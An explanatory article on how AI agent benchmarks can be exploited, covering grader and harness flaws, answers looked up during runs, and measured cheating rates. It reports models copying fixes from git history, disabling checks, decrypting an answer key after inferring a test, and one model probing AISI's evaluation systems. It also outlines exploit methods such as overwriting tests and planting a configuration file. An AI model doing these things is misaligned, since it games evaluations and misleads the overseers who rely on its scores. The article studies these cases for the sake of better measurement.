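The AgentBench exploit works on one group of database tasks and fails on everything else, because the benchmark mixes several types of task with different graders. The SkillsBench exploit scores 89.8%, which the paper loosely calls "near-perfect". Its nine failures came from technical problems with containers, not from any defence. The paper gives two sizes for Terminal-Bench, 89 tasks in its overview and 241 in its account of the exploit, and reports that the exploit passed all 241.

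These exploits differ greatly in difficulty. The AgentBench exploit needs only one reply, containing code that makes the comparison function return "true" from then on, so all later database tasks pass as well. The SkillsBench attack replaces the test programs in every folder where the harness might look for them, blocks attempts to download clean copies, and redirects any later attempt to correct the score to a decoy file.

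OSWorld combines several weaknesses. Its grader reads a list of favourite applications from the virtual computer on which the agent works, then runs that list as code. An agent can therefore store a command in that setting, and the command will run on the grading machine, where it could overwrite the scores of other tasks. On about 300 tasks, an agent can also create the file or output that the grader expects without doing the task. A further 30 tasks are impossible by design, and the grader passes any agent whose last action is to declare failure. The impossible requests in τ-bench have the same weakness.

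### Why one shared flaw outweighs many small ones

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks. Most of them affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, with little in between. To see what this does to the hack rate, let N be the number of tasks and Sⱼ the set of tasks that flaw j allows an agent to pass without doing them. With k flaws, the share of tasks open to exploitation is

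|S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ| / N

where the sign ∪ joins the sets and counts each task once. In SWE-bench Verified, a flaw in the tests of one task contributes at most 0.2 percentage points. The configuration-file flaw, if it works on all tasks as reported, contributes 100 points by itself. A maintainer could then repair every single-task flaw in the benchmark without lowering the hack rate at all. Closing one shared flaw does not lower it either if a second shared flaw covers the same tasks, and on six of the ten benchmarks a first round of patches failed to cut the hack rate by more than half.

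The number of flaws in a class does not reliably indicate how much damage they do. Most of the 219 flaws involve shipped answers, remote code execution, logic gaps or trust in untrusted output. BenchJack found fewer isolation failures, but these usually made every task exploitable at once. Among the main flaws behind the ten exploits, isolation failure and trust in untrusted output are the most common classes, each appearing on four benchmarks.

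This also explains how careful reviewers could miss the problem. The engineers who selected the Verified tasks for OpenAI were looking for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The configuration-file flaw is in software that all the tasks share, so each task could look sound. Hao Wang told Buntz that traditional software projects had a separate stage for system design, which many agent benchmarks skip.

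### Reward hacking and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The underlying problem, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*, is older than agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trace the discussion back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper. Designers often can't measure what they want directly, so they reward something that usually accompanies it. A system that optimises the reward may then find a way to raise it without achieving the goal. On an agent benchmark, the goal is a finished task and the reward is the grader's verdict.

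Strictly speaking, reward hacking is something a model does. BenchJack uses prepared scripts, so its exploits are better described as opportunities for reward hacking than as examples of it.

Zhu and colleagues had already looked for such weaknesses when they developed their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in July 2025. They based it on a study of 17 widely used agent benchmarks and on earlier reports of faults. The part on task validity includes checking whether the agent can access the gold answers. The part on outcome validity includes checking whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. The rest covers reporting, including whether the developers disclose known weaknesses and compare results with simple baselines.

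They then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity, and none met all the reporting criteria. Eight of the ten did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

Their most striking case, SWE-Lancer, closely resembles the BenchJack exploits. This benchmark of software jobs kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive, in a location the agent could read and write to. The password hid the tests' contents, but anyone could still list the files in the archive and overwrite them. An agent could therefore replace each test with a trivial one, such as a check that 1 equals 1, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

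The checklist is for general quality control, so unlike BenchJack, it also covers benchmark errors that lower agents' scores. In OSWorld's Chrome section, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. BenchJack looks only for ways to raise a score and keeps going until it reaches the highest score it can.

Zhu and colleagues estimated that two particular grading faults, loose matching and an unvalidated judge, inflated WebArena results by between 1.4% and 5.2%. The BenchJack exploit gained credit on all 812 WebArena tasks by chaining flaws together, and it relied partly on the fake judge.

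### Possible is not the same as used

A hack rate of 100% doesn't mean that any agent on the leaderboard cheated. Wang and colleagues say they did not show that leading models use these exploits in ordinary evaluations, and they accept that a model might find some of them hard to construct.

BenchJack has large advantages over an agent in a normal run. It can read the harness's code, test an attack repeatedly and reuse a successful attack on all the other tasks. Such an agent sees one task and its working environment, and usually gets no feedback from the grader before the run ends.

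Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, removed some of these advantages. They told three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to pass 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks by any shortcut they could find, but did not show them the grader's code. A judging model discarded the runs in which an agent had actually done the task. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no false alarms.

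The models were trying to cheat but hacked only 323 of the tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they hacked 13 of 89, although BenchJack's exploit passed every Terminal-Bench task it ran on. A later paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), describes what seems to be the same audit, with the same 3,632 hacking trajectories, but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%.

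Access to the grader's code probably explains part of the gap. Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips. The score depends on how long a reference program takes compared with the agent's program, so an agent can raise its score by slowing down the reference. One such attack produced an apparent speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the grader's code found this trick on the same task, while models that could read the code used it successfully twice.

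This protection may be weaker than it looks for benchmarks with public harnesses. SWE-bench's grading code is on the web, so a model could have learned how it works during training. The model could then exploit weaknesses in the test without having memorised any answers.

Even the 16% comes from models instructed to cheat, so researchers have to examine real runs to find out what happens without such instructions. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a scan, which lists the exploits a benchmark permits, from an audit of trajectories, which shows which of them models actually used.

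The gap between the two can be written down. Let xᵢ be 1 if some exploit could pass task i, and let eᵢ be 1 if a ranked agent passed the task through an exploit and would otherwise have failed it. An agent can't exploit a task that has no weakness, so eᵢ is never larger than xᵢ, and

(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Exploits can inflate a score by at most the share of tasks that are open to them. When that share is close to 1, this bound is almost useless. An agent's score of 80% could then be entirely earned, entirely the result of exploits, or anything in between.

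A low hack rate does not guarantee that a benchmark is secure. BenchJack can only show that an exploit exists, so its hack rates are lower limits on how much of a benchmark can be exploited. OSWorld's hack rate rose from 73% in the April audit to 100% in May, and a later attempt on AgentBench gained credit on 135 tasks of a type that the first exploit had not affected.

Leaderboard scores give a small clue about whether agents used exploits. If the reported hack rate is right, an agent that added the configuration file on every SWE-bench Verified task should pass all 500. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 of them on the Vals AI board, so it presumably did not use that exploit on every task. But each task is a separate run, so an agent could get the same score by solving most tasks properly and using an exploit only when it got stuck.

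## Answers looked up during the test: a case between the two

An agent that gets stuck on the Django login bug can look up the fix instead of forging a test result. The fix has been public for years, so if the agent has an internet connection, it can open the current version of Django and copy the two lines. *Run-time retrieval* means finding the gold answer during the test, either on the web or in the test environment.

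When an agent passes by looking up the answer, the effect resembles contamination, because the bug is fixed but the pass is weak evidence that the agent could fix the next one. The cause looks more like harness exploitation, because the agent could copy the fix only if the people who set up the test had left it accessible. Researchers weigh these two similarities differently, so they use different names for the problem.

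### Contamination, harness flaw or reward hacking?

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, treats looking up answers during the test as a kind of contamination. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the center by Hamin and Edelman, divides cheating into two categories. In *solution contamination*, a model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to score highly without doing the task as intended.

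Solution contamination and grader gaming both occurred in CAISI's own runs of SWE-bench Verified, though successful cases were rare. OpenAI's o3 contaminated its solution by downloading a newer version of the library it was supposed to fix and reading the corrected code. In a case of grader gaming, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to repair a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination from training data contamination because a model can look up the answer to a task that is newer than the model itself.

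*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) had already described the problem in agents that search the web. Its definition is narrower and covers clues that come from the evaluation set itself, such as a copy of the benchmark posted online. Read strictly, it would exclude the Django fix, which was in Django's repository before SWE-bench existed. The coding company Cursor uses the broader term "runtime contamination", although it calls the behaviour reward hacking in the title of its study.

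Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, count answers that an agent can reach during the test as a flaw in the benchmark. Their class "answers shipped with the test" includes gold answers that an agent can download from a public address. They list unrestricted internet access separately, under excessive permissions, because it does no immediate harm if there is nothing useful to find.

The label "contamination" makes clear that a passing answer is correct but may not reflect the skill. Calling the problem a harness flaw shows who can address it and lets an auditor report it before any model exploits it. "Reward hacking" draws attention to the model, which helps when two models have the same access and only one looks for answers. However, the term also suggests intent, and an agent can come across an answer in ordinary search results without looking for it.

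### One gold patch in four places

Five hypothetical cases help show where the boundary lies. In the first four, the same gold patch could be in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in the repository's history, on the public web or in a file that the grader uses. In the fifth, there is no gold patch, and the agent changes the grader instead.

In the table, a fresh task is one whose fix is newer than the model's training data. A sealed environment gives the agent no internet connection, no later history and no access to the grader's files.

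| Where the answer is | When the agent gets access | Does a fresh task remove the problem? | Does a sealed environment remove it? | Does the trajectory show it? | Who can fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | In training | Yes | No | Rarely | The model's developer, or benchmark builders who write new tasks |
| Repository's git history | During the run | No, if the copy includes the later fix | Yes | Usually | Whoever builds the task's environment |
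| Public web | During the run | No, if the fix is online | Yes | Usually | Whoever runs the evaluation |
| File used by the grader | During the run | No | Yes | Usually | The benchmark's maintainers |
| No answer; the agent alters the grader | During the run or grading | No | Not if the attack is in the submitted patch | Usually | The benchmark's maintainers |

If Django's developers fixed a bug last week, no current model could have trained on the fix, but an agent with internet access could read it on GitHub. Sealing the environment would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop a model from using a fix it learned in training. Run-time retrieval therefore belongs with harness exploitation, based on when it happens and how it can be prevented.

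Looking up an answer is more like data contamination in its effect on the code, since a copied gold patch fixes the bug and an altered grader does not. Sealing the environment may not stop an attack on the grader, because an agent can include the configuration file described earlier in its patch without reaching anything outside its workspace.

A stricter kind of fresh task has a solution that nobody has ever published. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the startup Datacurve, has 113 tasks that its contributors wrote from scratch and never merged into the original projects, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks. This protects against memorised fixes and lookups in the project's history or on the web. The grader's files could still leak, and an agent could still tamper with the grader.

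Some runs don't fit neatly into any row. In Cursor's study, one agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote into its code the exact error message that the tests checked for. It had looked up the test rather than the fix, so the pass does not show that it repaired the bug. Memory can also make a lookup easier, since a model that recalls which version of a library fixed a bug can download that version directly.

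I'd therefore keep run-time retrieval separate from both threats.

A single label would hide either that the submitted fix works or that the test's organisers could have prevented the copying.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

The most detailed figures on coding agents come from Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own model, Composer 2.5. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026) reports an audit of 731 SWE-bench Pro trajectories from an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 at "Max", its highest effort setting.

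A second AI agent audited the runs. It read each task description and the full trajectory, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether the first agent had retrieved the known answer. In 63% of the successful runs, the first agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

The agent found answers in two main ways:

- **On the public web:** in 57% of all trajectories, it found the merged pull request or the corrected file and reproduced the fix almost word for word. On a task from the database project Apache Druid, for example, it asked GitHub which files the merged pull request had changed.
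- **In the git history:** in 9% of all trajectories, it searched the copy of the repository in its own workspace for the later commit (a saved change) that fixed the bug, and extracted the patch.

These two figures are shares of all runs, while the 63% is a share of successful runs, so they need not add up.

Sometimes an agent could tell from its environment that an answer existed. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench to other programming languages, concerned a 2019 bug in the command-line tool jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in its container, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and started looking for the solution. Another agent found a web page that mirrored SWE-bench, including the hidden tests and gold patch.

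Cursor then built a stricter harness and ran the benchmarks again. Before each run, the harness replaces the repository's history with a single commit, and it restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks internet access except to an approved list of package registries, the sites from which programs download the libraries they need.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard | SWE-bench Pro, strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard | SWE-bench Multilingual, strict |
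|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | Fell by less than 1 point | | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points on SWE-bench Pro and Composer 2.5 lost 20.7, the largest drop in the study. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth of 18 model configurations in the standard harness to last in the strict one.

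Jain concludes that this behaviour is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models. The Claude results fit this conclusion, but the GPT models did not show the same increase. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, depending on their settings. Agents also tried to find the answers more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

Cursor has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents, and the article recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the company published a result that made its own model look worst, and it no longer treats Composer's standard SWE-bench Pro score as reliable. The drop in scores is stronger evidence than the audit because it does not depend on the AI auditor, for which Jain gives no error rate.

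Even so, the drop only approximates how much retrieval helped. Blocking the internet also removes documentation and other legitimate help, which could make the drop too large. But the strict harness may still have allowed some retrieval through the approved package registries. In CAISI's runs, o3 used a package manager to install the latest version of a library and read the fixed source code. If Cursor's registries offered newer versions of the projects under repair, an agent could have done the same.

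### Fixes left in the git history

Benchmark builders can easily leave answers in the history kept by Git, the software that tracks changes in these projects. Using Git to reset the files to their state before the fix does not delete later commits, so an agent can list those commits with one command and print the fix with another.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that the benchmark's original setup did only this reset. CAIS saw agents use both the history and the web in its own runs, so Cursor's observation is not specific to its own setup. CAIS blocked both routes but warned that more capable models might find others.

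Datacurve found that model families differed widely in how often they looked up the answer. It drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, ran each three times with ten model configurations, and had a language model review the results. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026 that the reviewer marked more than 12% of the runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and by Opus 4.7 as cheating. In those runs, the agents had taken the merged fix from the repository's history. Gemini models did this in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

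VentureBeat reported that the copied fixes made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. In a later talk, *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), a founding engineer at Datacurve, gave the same percentages for how often the models tried to recover the fix, which would be a different quantity. VentureBeat's version is probably right, because it is more specific and fits the 12% figure. The sample is small, at about 90 runs per model, and 12% of that is about 11 runs.

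Datacurve's result for Opus 4.6 seems to conflict with Cursor's. If a quarter of the model's passes came from copied fixes, its score should have fallen sharply once Cursor hid the history and the web, yet it fell by less than one point. The two companies used different setups, and the prompt affects how often agents look for answers. Opus 4.6 may also have copied fixes for bugs it could have repaired anyway, which would not have inflated its score.

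Datacurve sells training data and was promoting DeepSWE as a better benchmark, but DeepSWE's first version had a similar weakness. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (June 2026) acknowledged that an agent could have found a solution in the git history if someone had since merged a similar change into the original project. The company checked the projects as of June 5 and found no such changes, so it considers the earlier scores sound. The new version deletes all later history anyway.

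The clearest case of a corrected score is IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model from IQuestLab. The lab first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review on a technology site, the lab had used outdated containers that still held later commits. It reran the benchmark in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. Outsiders had noticed the model looking up answers because IQuestLab published its trajectories, and a Hacker News commenter took that openness as a sign that the mistake was honest.

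Accounts differ on what share of the results the lookups affected. Wang and colleagues write that IQuest-Coder got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the history, which would be about 100 tasks. If the quarter refers to all runs instead, it could include failed attempts. The correction lowered the model's score by 5.2 points, or 26 tasks. If Wang and colleagues are right, the model probably solved most of the copied tasks without help the second time.

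### Search agents that find the questions online

On question-answering benchmarks, an agent can find a question and its answer on the same page. Han and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. On about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, an agent compared its own answer with the one it had found and submitted the found answer.

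The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%. The questions were the same in both runs, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. The effect on the whole benchmark is small, around half a point if the 15% means percentage points, but the gap between leading models can be little more than that. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

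Hugging Face is only one source. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a different group from the BenchJack team, studied medical questions, which exam-preparation sites and forums often reproduce. They distinguish three levels of leakage:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include pages that point to the benchmark, such as one with its name in the address.
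- **Question context:** the agent opens a page with the wording of the question or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer:** the page contains both the question and the correct answer.

The main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba. On MedMCQA, one of the older benchmarks, it could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It correctly answered 97.5% of the questions with an explicit leak. Across the benchmarks, the researchers estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%.

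That estimate is less reliable than Han and colleagues' result because it compares different questions and assumes they are about equally hard. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90.2% on questions where it found no benchmark pages and 86.1% on questions where it did. One likely reason is that harder questions lead to longer searches, which give an agent more chances to find the benchmark.

### Isn't looking things up part of the job?

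Programmers search for existing solutions all the time. If a company runs an old version of Django and hits the login bug, the best response is to find the official fix and copy it. An agent that spent an hour working out its own fix would be less useful. VentureBeat made this point about Claude's use of the git history, which it said could count as either cheating or resourcefulness.

Whether an agent may look up answers depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. CAISI asks whether the information would be available in the real situation the test imitates. SWE-bench imitates a developer facing an unsolved bug, who couldn't look up a fix that hasn't been written yet. Jain accepts that other tests may rightly include internet access and project history, and objects only when that access changes what the score means.

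A simple calculation shows how much this matters to someone choosing an agent. Let f be the share of their bugs for which a fix already exists and is easy to find. Let a be the agent's success rate on those bugs, and b its success rate on bugs with no published fix. The overall success rate is then

p = f × a + (1 − f) × b

In a standard run of SWE-bench Pro, every task has a published fix, so f is 1 and the score estimates a. A team working on new bugs in private code has an f close to 0 and needs to know b. Cursor's strict harness gives a rough estimate of b, though it may be slightly low because the agent also loses access to documentation. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in the standard run and 73.0% under the strict harness. At those rates, a team that could find existing fixes for one bug in ten would expect a success rate of about 74.4%, assuming its bugs were otherwise like those in the benchmark.

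Search agents are tested on their ability to look things up, so Han and colleagues recommend evaluating them on benchmarks designed for search, such as BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. An agent can still retrieve the wrong material on these benchmarks.

When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the model usually searched for the facts as intended. But on two questions, after long, fruitless searches, it inferred that it might be taking a test. It then identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions but failed for technical reasons.

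A more thorough check by Anthropic flagged 11 questions that a team of Claude agents had answered in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57% (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). The check also flagged three questions for a single agent. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, so that score may slightly understate the agent's ability.

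BrowseComp should reward finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypting its answer key bypasses that search. Anthropic did not treat the episode as an alignment failure, because it had placed no restrictions on how the model could search. That is a reasonable judgment about the model's conduct, but it doesn't make the answers valid evidence of search skill. Unstated rules can also distort comparisons between models. CAISI's *Background* points out that loopholes effectively penalise models that stick more closely to the intent of the instructions.

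## Whether agents and submitters exploit harnesses in practice

An argument from BenchJack's near-perfect scores to inflated leaderboards needs four premises:

1. The benchmarks have flaws that let an agent pass without doing the task.
2. Agents can find these flaws during a run.
3. Agents use the flaws they find, even when nobody tells them to.
4. Nobody removes the resulting passes from the score.

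The audit settles the first premise. The others concern the behaviour of agents and of the people who run leaderboards.

Each premise narrows down the one before it, so their effects multiply. Let x be the share of tasks with a weakness, q the share of those on which the agent finds it, u the share of those finds that the agent uses to pass, and r the share of those passes that stay in the score. The agent could have done some of these tasks honestly, so let s be the share that it would otherwise have failed. The inflation from harness exploitation is then

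x × q × u × r × s

BenchJack found x close to 1 on most of its benchmarks. But if an agent finds the flaw on 10% of tasks, exploits it on a fifth of those, and would otherwise have failed half of the tasks where it does so, its score rises by only 1 percentage point, even if nobody reviews the runs.

Studies that seem to disagree often measure different parts of this product. When researchers tell agents to cheat, they mostly learn about x × q. When they plant a weakness where agents will easily find it, q is high, so they learn about u. Logs of ordinary runs give only the combined value of x × q × u.

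### Can agents find the flaws?

Agents told to cheat do find flaws, though not easily. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), which seems to describe the same audit as Zhong and colleagues, reports 3,632 successful hacks from more than 40,000 attempts, or fewer than one in ten. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports that a quarter of the runs that passed the grader were honest solutions, despite the instruction to cheat.

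In ordinary runs, agents sometimes try attacks similar to ones that work, but fail. When CAISI searched its logs in 2025, it found that all five models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had edited test files on at least one task, which gained them nothing. OpenAI's o3 also tried, without being prompted, to make the tests import a newer copy of the library by adding a file called `sitecustomize.py`, which Python loads when it starts. This never worked either, but it is similar to BenchJack's exploit, which also adds a file that changes how the tests run.

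More recent attempts have gone beyond the test files. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking task that a setup error had made impossible. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against weaker infrastructure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) cites this incident, among others, as evidence that leading models can break their own test environments.

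### How often do agents cheat unprompted?

CAISI's review comes closest to measuring ordinary benchmark runs, since the center had collected the logs for other purposes. A language model searched the logs for cheating, and people checked every successful attempt it found. The rates are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

Hamin and Edelman report from this review that 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified passed through run-time retrieval and 0.2% through gaming the grader. Together these amount to only seven passes in about 2,490 runs, two by o3 and five by o4-mini. On Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, 0.3% of runs passed because the agent had found the answer online.

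The highest rate, 4.8%, comes from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a particular software vulnerability. Some agents produced the required effect without using that vulnerability. GPT-4o, for example, should have sent a request that trapped the server in an endless loop, but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding.

AISI's more recent analysis also covers hacking tasks, in which the agent looks for a secret string, called a flag, within set rules. AISI counted attempts to cheat whether or not they succeeded, and every model it tested made some without being prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model: 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

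*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates on 23 Cybench tasks. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models with web search. In the baseline condition, which had no instruction about cheating, 21 of the 22 cheated at least once. Most of this behaviour was run-time retrieval, such as searching for published solutions or reading the flag from a file. No rule in the baseline forbade the agents to use their search tool, so it's debatable whether all of this was cheating.

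Other researchers build environments with shortcuts in them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data and programming tasks in a workspace that also contained material from the grader. In one task, an agent had to search a 50 MB log for certain records. In one run, o3 came across a file with the precomputed answers and copied them.

Roth and colleagues placed a folder with the reference solution and the tests inside the agent's workspace on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Software recorded every time an agent opened these files, so the measurement needed no judge. It does not show whether an agent passed because it read them. It is also uncertain how clearly agents were forbidden to open the files. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as telling agents to stay out, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for.

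The widest range comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest.

| Source | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman, 2025 | Runs that passed through cheating | 0.1% to 4.8%, depending on benchmark and type |
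| AISI, July 2026 | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 9.1% to 14.1% for the four models above |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, July 2026 | Baseline runs with an attempt to cheat | 0% to 65.2%, depending on the model; average 33.0% |
| Thaman, 2026 | Runs with an exploit, on standard tasks | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| Roth and colleagues, August 2026 | Runs in which the agent opened the planted files, without any warning | 22.7% to 47.7%, depending on the model |
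| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Runs with cheating | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |

### Why the rates differ so much

Reported cheating rates vary even on a single benchmark, partly because studies define cheating differently. On Cybench, CAISI found cheating in 0.3% of all runs. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, reviewed 464 successful runs from a public collection and found cheating in 3.4%. Kouremetis and colleagues found it in 37.1% of successful runs. They counted a pass as cheated if the agent had cheated at any point, and they treated searching the agent's own environment for the flag as cheating. Their agents also had web search, and many of their models were newer.

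Gray Swan's definition is wider still. In one of its examples, as Faisal describes it, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. That is bad conduct, but it doesn't exploit a grader. Gray Swan's rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but much less useful for estimating how many leaderboard passes are false.

How often agents cheat depends at least as much on the task. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other tests of reward hacking. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of those tasks, but on at most 2% of the programming problems in EvilGenie. METR had found a similar contrast in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 hacked about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a small suite of AI research tasks, but under 1% on HCAST,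 a larger and more varied suite. METR thought the likely reason was that agents could see the scoring code on RE-Bench.

Agents also cheat more when tasks are harder to complete honestly. Thaman made the tasks harder without adding shortcuts, for example by using more data and tighter time limits. Cheating rates rose for all 13 models, to between 1.2% and 22.3%. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks cheated occasionally on the harder ones, though these increases are too small to mean much by themselves. This is a problem for benchmark builders, who keep making tasks harder as models improve.

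The wording of the prompt can change the rate severalfold. When Kouremetis and colleagues told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer, attempts fell from 33.0% to 18.6% of runs. A sterner prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced them to 8.5%. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, a general warning about unintended solutions lowered the rate for four of the five models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. Even when told not to read the folder, Gemini opened the files in 16.3% of runs.

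*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents shared their work. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated after hearing that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Cheating rates from single-agent runs may therefore be a poor guide to leaderboard entries in which several agents work together.

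Finally, models differ in how often they cheat, and capability doesn't seem to be the main reason. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and suspects that training methods matter more. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models with the same base model is consistent with this. The one trained mainly on examples cheated in 0.6% of runs, while the one trained through reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

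Given all this, there is no single rate of exploitation that a reader could subtract from a leaderboard score.

### Would the agent have passed anyway?

Kouremetis and colleagues leave s out of the formula above, so they don't account for tasks the agent cheated on but could have done honestly. In their baseline, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs passed without cheating, and they attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating.

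The paper's results with the stricter prompts suggest a smaller effect. In the baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks and cheated on 11 of those. With the milder instruction not to cheat, it passed 20, all cleanly. In the paper's most extreme case, GPT-5.4, only two of ten baseline passes were clean, so the paper calls the score inflated fivefold. With the milder instruction, the model had nine clean passes.

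Across the 21 models with results in both conditions, clean passes rose from 130 to 174, while total passes hardly changed (205 and 204). If the 174 clean passes show what these models can do without cheating, cheating added about 6 points to the average score rather than 15. This estimate is rough because each model tried each task only once per prompt. Still, agents evidently took shortcuts on many tasks they could have solved legitimately.

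### The top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard

These experiments and log reviews provide little evidence about the entries on a public leaderboard. Stein and colleagues looked for violations in 1,264 successful trajectories from seven high-scoring entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They used Meerkat, a program that groups similar trajectories and has an AI agent search the groups.

Across six of the entries, with 900 trajectories in total, Meerkat found only one attempt to exploit the harness. The agent had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python, but it altered the original program and its input data to make the expected output easier to match. The harness restored the data and found no Python program, so the attempt failed.

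That is fewer exploits than the experiments would suggest. Models told to cheat hacked 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Claude Opus 5 opened Roth and colleagues' planted files in about 31% of runs. Multiplying these shares would put exploits in 4% to 5% of runs. The leaderboard entries used older models, and Meerkat may have missed some cases because many trajectories were incomplete and people reviewed only some of the suspicious ones. But the most likely explanation is that agents seldom find a flaw in the grader when they aren't looking for one.

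The seventh entry was the leader, ForgeCode, with a score of 81.8%. Its agent scaffold loaded an `AGENTS.md` file that was not part of the benchmark and evidently contained the answers to two tasks. One task asked which language-processing model had ranked highest on a particular leaderboard. The file contained the expected answer and a note that an earlier run had failed by giving a different one. The other task was to infer a network of causes, represented as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), from data. In all five successful runs, the agent skipped the analysis and wrote down what it called "the known correct DAG from guidelines".

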